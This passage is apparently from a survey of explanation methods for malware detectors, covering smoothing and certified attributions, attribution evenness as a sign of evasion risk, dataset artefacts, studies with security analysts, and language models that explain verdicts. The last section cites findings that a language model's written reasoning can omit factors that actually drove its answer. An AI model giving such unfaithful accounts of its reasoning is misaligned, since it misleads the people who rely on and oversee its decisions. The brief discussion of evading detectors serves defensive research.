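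A changed program must also still run. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, note that adding an unused permission leaves an app's behaviour intact, while removing a feature can easily break it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) similarly notes that some parts of the feature space don't correspond to any working program. Results for images therefore don't carry over directly to programs, because almost any small change to an image yields another valid image.

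The obstacle still exists for methods that change only the list of features, but it no longer protects a detector's verdicts, because *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that attacks that change the program itself get around it. This evidence is about evading detection, and there is much less evidence about attacks on explanations. Baniecki and Biecek's table of such attacks has only one study on PDF and Android data, and most of the others used images or ordinary tabular data. Still, a defender has little reason to assume that explanations are safer than verdicts.

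### Smoothing and what it costs

Dombrowski and colleagues' first defence leaves the detector unchanged and computes the explanation on a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. The entropy detector can be written as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, so the same replacement can be made there too. The last column shows a file whose first section clearly decides the score.

| Function used for the explanation | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Change divided by distance | Gradient at (0.9, 0.1) |
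|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 46 | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 5 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.5 | (0.69, 0.31) |

With $\beta=10$ the explanation is twenty times as stable as with ReLU and still correct for the clear case, but with $\beta=1$ it assigns almost a third of the credit to a section that the detector does not use. The right value depends on the scale of the network's activations. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value of about 1 worked well for their image networks.

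In their experiments, smoothing restored much of the original map after a manipulation. Smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the defence. They show these gains only in plots. Smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that softplus, with a smoother form of pooling, also lowered the infidelity of integrated gradients considerably.

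SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies also makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the averaged gradient's Lipschitz measure. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by the amount of noise, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on images. Each pair in the table gives the value without averaging, then with it.

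| Images and explanation | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Averaging roughly halved the sensitivity on ImageNet but didn't reduce it for gradient times input on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Infidelity never rose, so the added stability didn't reduce this kind of accuracy. But averaging also cut the sensitivity of guided backpropagation on MNIST from 0.85 to 0.23, even though that method ignores a network's last layer. Malware poses a further problem because the noisy copies, like most points on the path of integrated gradients, match no real app.

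### Certified bounds

Smoothing makes manipulation harder but usually gives no guarantee for a particular explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for each pixel of a saliency map:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and explain each copy.
2. Mark each pixel in each map as important if it ranks in the top $K$ per cent, and as unimportant otherwise.
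3. Certify the pixel if it gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and leave it undecided if not.

A change to the image cannot alter a certified pixel's mark in the smoothed map if its length is below $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the procedure estimates the probability from samples. Earlier certificates covered only the overall similarity of two maps.

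Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE best balanced the share of certified pixels, the location of highlighted areas and the results of a deletion test. More noise extends the guarantee but worsens the underlying classifier's performance, and a higher threshold leaves more pixels undecided.

The guaranteed range can be very small. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is about 0.17. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ordinary ImageNet input, that allows each value to change by about a ninth of one brightness step out of 255. The same certificate would not cover any change to yes-or-no features, because changing even one permission is a change of length 1. Covering that change with $\tau=0.9$ would require $\sigma=0.78$, which would push each feature past the midpoint between "absent" and "present" in about a quarter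 of the noisy copies.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and giving overly cautious guarantees. Their probabilistic version, which they tested on images and text, works with any attribution method. They report that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability.

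None of these certificates helps against a tampered model. Baniecki and Biecek found in 2023 that no published defence clearly addressed backdoors in explanations.

### Even attributions and evasion

An explanation might also show how easily an attacker could evade the detector. If a verdict depends on a few strong features, a few changes may reverse it. Melis and colleagues tested this idea on two collections of Android apps, using DREBIN's features. The Drebin collection has 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract collection has 12,735 from 2014 to 2016. Each also has more than 110,000 harmless apps.

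The researchers trained five classifiers on 60,000 apps at a time. Four were linear: a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, ridge regression and Sec-SVM, an SVM that limits the size of every weight so that no feature can dominate. The fifth was a non-linear SVM. They then simulated attackers who knew the classifier and could only add features, and scored each classifier's robustness as the number of added features grew.

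One of their two measures of evenness is the average size of the attributions as a fraction of the largest:

$$\mathcal{E}_2=\frac1m\,\frac{\sum_i|r_i|}{\max_i|r_i|}$$

Here $r_i$ are the $m$ attributions considered. For example, attributions of (2, 1, 0) have an evenness of 0.5. When both are computed over the same features, evenness equals one minus the sparsity score of Warnecke and colleagues. If more even attributions make evasion harder, the short explanations that analysts prefer may be a sign that the detector is easier to evade.

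The other measure, $\mathcal{E}_1$, depends on how quickly the largest attributions add up to the total. The table gives its correlation with robustness across malicious apps, using integrated gradients with an all-zero reference.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
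| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The link is clear on the older collection. On the newer one, it is weaker for every classifier except the non-linear SVM, for which it hardly changed. Melis and colleagues write that all the Tesseract correlations were significant at the 0.01 level, but their table doesn't support this for ridge regression.

The plain gradient gave no reliable signal. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every app, so no correlation exists. For the non-linear SVM, the correlation was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, which would have led a developer to the opposite conclusion.

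The correlations between apps are weaker evidence than they look. The simulated attackers added features that the app lacked, and those features have an attribution of 0 when the reference is all zeros. Against any one linear classifier, attackers can add much the same features to every malicious app, so differences in robustness probably come mainly from the apps' starting scores. Apps with many suspicious features would tend to have both high scores and even attributions.

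Comparing classifiers is closer to what a developer needs. Those with more even attributions detected more malware under attack. Attackers had to add more than 20 features on average to evade Sec-SVM, though its detection rate without an attack was slightly lower. But the comparison covered only five classifiers, none of them a neural network, and Sec-SVM's designers had built it to spread its weights. Evenness takes little compute to measure, since gradient times input needs one gradient per app, while a simulated attack can take thousands of steps. A developer could use evenness to decide which detectors to attack first, but not as a substitute for attacking them.

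## Whether explanations reveal a classifier's mistakes

Developers often want explanations because they suspect something is wrong with a classifier. Several teams have used explanations to find real faults in malware detectors. In controlled experiments, however, people mostly missed faults they hadn't been told about, and studies with security analysts have found little evidence that explanations improve their decisions.

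### Artefacts in the security datasets

After scoring explanation methods on four detectors, Warnecke and colleagues read the explanations as an analyst would. Counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations for malicious PDF documents. In this dataset, 88% of the malicious documents contain JavaScript, compared with about 6% of the harmless ones. Attackers do use JavaScript to run code from a document, so the pattern isn't an artefact. But half of the dataset is malicious, so a rule that flagged every document with JavaScript would be right about 91% of the time, and a network can score well by learning little else. An attacker could evade such a detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. The rule would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one document in a hundred were malicious, only 13% of the documents it flagged would be malicious.

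Other features in the PDF explanations had no plausible link to security, such as the number of boxes in US letter format. On Android, the explanations for several harmless apps were based on a touchscreen, an entry in the phone's launcher and permission to use the internet. All three are common in malicious apps too, and Warnecke and colleagues call them an artefact. Semicolons, brackets and equality signs ranked high in the explanations for the code-flaw detector, which suggests it had overfitted its training code.

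Some explanations were reassuring. Those for malicious apps on Drebin+ highlighted sending text messages and reading the SIM card's country, which fits malware that secretly texts premium-rate numbers. For the bytecode detector DAMD, integrated gradients and LRP marked the same instructions in every app of the GoldDream family, all from a function that intercepts incoming texts and calls and saves them for later upload. Warnecke and colleagues report artefacts in all four systems, but for DAMD they describe only sensible evidence like this.

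The researchers identified the artefacts by reading explanations and judging what each feature means. Retraining the detectors without the touchscreen feature or the semicolons would show how much the verdicts depended on those features.

### Old malware and new harmless apps

In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) used explanations to find out why published detectors score up to 99%. They suspected that the high scores came from a difference in the apps' ages, because public malware collections are often old, while researchers usually download their harmless apps from current stores.

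The team collected 33,000 malicious and 132,000 harmless apps from 2010 to 2020 and rebuilt three published detectors, including DREBIN. They trained and tested each on balanced datasets with different dates. They then used Android's documentation to mark features that Google had added, removed or discouraged during the decade. The table gives DREBIN's accuracy and the share of apps with at least one such feature among the ten most important.

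| Dates of the apps | Accuracy | Added feature in top ten, malicious / harmless | Removed feature in top ten, malicious / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% / 49% | 83% / 37% |
| Malicious 2018–2020, harmless 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% / 10% | 30% / 43% |
| Malicious 2010–2012, harmless 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% / 90% | 84% / 25% |

For example, a 2013 component for showing Google's advertisements counted strongly as evidence that an app was harmless when the harmless apps were newer, and as evidence of malware when the malicious apps were newer.

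To confirm that the detector had learned dates, Liu and colleagues trained DREBIN on old malware and new harmless apps, then tested it on new malware and old harmless apps. Its accuracy was 14%, and just under 10% when they swapped the training and test sets. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so DREBIN was mostly sorting apps by age.

Reading individual explanations would probably not have exposed the fault. A removed feature appeared in the top ten for 83% of malicious apps when the dates matched and 84% when the malware was older. One of these features, a call that reads the device's identifier, also suggests spying. It was among the top features of the malicious app that Fan and colleagues explained. Liu and colleagues list that study among six whose malware was older than their harmless apps. An analyst would find the feature plausible, although the detector may have learned it partly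 as a sign of the app's age.

Swapping the datasets provides the stronger evidence and requires no explanation method. The explanations also indicated which features encoded the dates, and they are reliable on this point for DREBIN, a linear model.

### Planted faults

In their 2020 study of debugging, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers to see which ones explanations would reveal. They first pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When the trained network was shown the backgrounds alone, it labeled 97% of them with the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

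All 15 explanation methods gave weight to the background. Their maps had a structural similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 with a ground-truth map, but that map came partly from an explanation of the bare background, which makes a high score easier to reach. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a simpler map that marked the whole background evenly, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

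The 54 people in the study, who rated dog-breed classifiers for sale, were less certain than these scores might suggest. On a scale from 1 (definitely not ready) to 5 (definitely ready), the median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier | Classifier that used the background | Classifier trained with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
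| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the second classifier highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the third classifier, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

The explanations did little to identify wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images in the bird-and-dog task. They compared each affected image's explanation with one from a network that had learned its correct label, and the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. The explanation methods may be only partly responsible for this result. The network trained on the flipped labels reached 93.2% accuracy on its training images. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn as many as two thirds of them, and a faithful explanation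 of those images should hardly change.

### Artefacts nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the bird-and-dog experiment, don't know where to look. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they gave one class an artefact: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

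They measured a network's reliance on an artefact $c$ by adding it to images and counting how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\ne j\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A network that scored above 0.85 for an artefact counted as relying on it, and one that scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class counted as normal. The networks estimated a child's age group from hand X-rays, and the table gives structural similarities for the hospital tag on those X-rays.

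| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray: map from the network that relies on the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray: map from the normal network, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| X-ray without a tag: map from one network against map from the other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

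The methods highlight a visible tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network doesn't (second row). For dog breeds, the gradient's maps matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relies on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

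The last row covers a user who has no tagged X-rays. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so it would raise no suspicion. The other three methods gave rather different maps, but the maps from two normal networks with different starting weights might differ as much. In practice, a user also has no second network to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of them heard about possible artefacts in advance. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

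| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad lowered its rating by a point even without a warning, so the maps may have raised some doubt. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may reveal unknown artefacts after all.

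A suspected artefact is easier to find because anyone who can name a feature can test it without an explanation. They add the feature to some files, delete it from others and count how many of the classifier's verdicts change, as in the formula above for images.

An analyst who doesn't already suspect an artefact must first come across it. If it occurs in 1% of apps, a random sample of 50 apps has about a 61% chance of missing it. If it occurs in 10% of apps, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The analyst must then recognise the artefact as meaningless among other features, some of which may rank highly because of errors in the explanation method.

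This accounts for much of the difference between the successes and the failures. Touchscreens and semicolons are so common that a handful of explanations will include them, and Liu and colleagues already suspected the dates. An artefact that is rare, or spread over many features like a blurred background, can easily go unnoticed. Summaries can also hide artefacts. Mohammed and Zhang point out that earlier research on malware classifiers often reported only the importance of broad groups of features, such as strings or headers, which doesn't show whether the detector relies on a suspicious command or on a leftover fragment of text.

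### What the analyst reads into an explanation

In the snippet that reserves room for 50 characters and copies 100, a program replaces the two numbers with the placeholders `INT0` and `INT1` before passing the code to the flaw detector's network. The network never receives either number, but a programmer who sees both highlighted in the source code will naturally conclude that the network detected that 100 characters don't fit into 50. If the program numbers its placeholders in order of appearance, a safe snippet with the two sizes swapped would produce the same tokens and get the same classification.

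Analysts can also read too much into app features. A flag for permission to send texts is 1 whether the app secretly texts a premium-rate number or waits for its user to press "send". When an explanation highlights this flag, the analyst already knows about premium-rate fraud and infers it. The highlighted flag is a good reason to look at the code, but the detector has not found any fraud.

Analysts can also choose which explanation to believe based on what they expect to see. Bhusal and colleagues showed one expert the top ten features that eight methods had found for malicious PDF documents. The expert wanted to use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. An analyst who chooses this way favours plausible explanations, and would reject a faithful one if the detector had learned an artefact. The expert was more open to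 a surprising SHAP feature, a property of the document's author field, but wanted real examples in which it had helped.

A second expert examined explanations of an alert from system logs. Half of the methods gave the greatest weight to an event that the expert thought should not have been chosen at all. The expert also asked for a confidence level for each ranking, which the explanations didn't include. Because the interviews covered only one person per task, they can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

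### Studies with security analysts

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested explanations in a working security team and reported the results in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022). Eleven analysts handled alerts from a classifier of PDF files and macros, and the researchers added TreeSHAP charts of the ten most important features. Software recorded the analysts' clicks for 36 days before the charts were added and 43 days after.

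The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the team promoted 17 for closer investigation. Analysts opened an older form of explanation in two of the nine cases before the switch to new charts, and opened the charts in two of the eight cases afterwards. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report that the charts didn't improve accuracy, but the evidence is weak because they recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right, and only four cases involved an explanation.

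The analysts' low use of the charts is more informative, though the charts were in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. Analysts could already consult the file itself and other tools, and they didn't routinely check why one of several detectors had raised an alert. The people who maintained the model showed more interest. Explanations suit their work better because they look for wrong predictions and borderline cases to add to the training data. The three maintainers interviewed wanted the charts to show the classifier's confidence in its prediction as well.

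More recent studies examine whether explanations change trust. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept a system's output even at lower accuracy if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. They may behave differently at work, but the finding is still worrying because an unfaithful explanation can also seem relevant.

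Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) found a different effect in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*. In their experiment, 139 people with security knowledge decided which internet domains to block, with or without explanations of an AI system's advice. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust afterwards and performed no better. Interviews and comments suggested that participants applied their own criteria, and that seeing the system's criteria made them doubt it. They probably didn't doubt the system mainly when it was wrong, since that should have improved their performance.

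The form of the explanation may matter. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks with a small group of participants, the style of explanation affected decision accuracy, workload and how well trust matched the system's reliability. Singh and Mulgund report in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that professionals moved their attention from the original signal to the explanation, so the explanation shifted their mental effort without removing it. Accuracy figures can miss this drawback.

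### Verdicts explained in prose

Explanations often fail to match the concepts analysts work with, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). This survey recommends using language models to translate explanations into those concepts. One system it describes adds details of the network protocol to the model's prompt, and analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and useful than the model's ordinary output.

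A language model that writes these explanations may have very little information. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, the language model receives the detector's score, its verdict and the five feature groups with the largest SHAP values, but not the individual features. Any sentence it writes about what a suspicious string does would therefore be a guess. The paper's evaluation used only five files, three of them malicious. Giving the model more material may not fix the problem. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* warns that documents retrieved indiscriminately can add noise and lead to misleading explanations.

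In other systems, a language model examines the evidence itself. *AsmRAG* (2026) detects malware by retrieving known code that does similar things, and writes an explanation that refers to the match. To test 500 explanations, its developers split them into 2,148 claims, such as "uses XOR-based string decryption". A language model checked each claim against the machine instructions in three runs, and the majority vote decided the result. It classified 91.1% of the claims as supported, 6.3% as partly supported and 2.6% as unsupported. Human experts agreed well with these judgments on a sample of 200 claims.

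Explanations contained about 4.3 claims on average. If errors were independent, about 11% of explanations would include at least one unsupported claim, and a third would include at least one that was not fully supported. *AsmRAG* calls this a test of faithfulness, but the test checks whether the claims are true of the code. A claim that a program uses XOR decryption can be true even if the decryption did not influence the verdict.

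*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) also measures the correctness of explanations. Models had to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and another model scored the text from 1 to 5 against a description of the real attack. Average scores ranged from 3.79 for classifying activity to 4.64 for detecting an intruder's movement between machines. The comparison included only attacks that the models had correctly identified, so the scores don't cover explanations of false alarms, where an analyst most needs help spotting a mistake.

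In *MARS* (2026), a language model lists claims about a file, each with a category and a severity, and fixed rules outside the model turn these into a score. This part of the process is faithful by design, because an analyst can repeat the calculation and see how each claim affected the score. But the claims may be false or vary from run to run, and the rules don't show why the model made those claims. *MARS* cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who found that written explanations can omit factors that influenced an answer. It also cites Lanham and colleagues, who altered models' written reasoning and found that its effect on the answer varied between tasks and models.

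The same kind of intervention would work for malware. An experimenter could replace the XOR decryption mentioned in an explanation with code that does nothing, then run the classifier again. If the verdict never changes across such tests, the stated reason probably wasn't necessary for it, although other evidence in the file may have been enough. The experimenter could also change an irrelevant detail that the explanation omits, such as the file's name. If that alone reverses the verdict, the original explanation failed to reveal a fault in the classifier.
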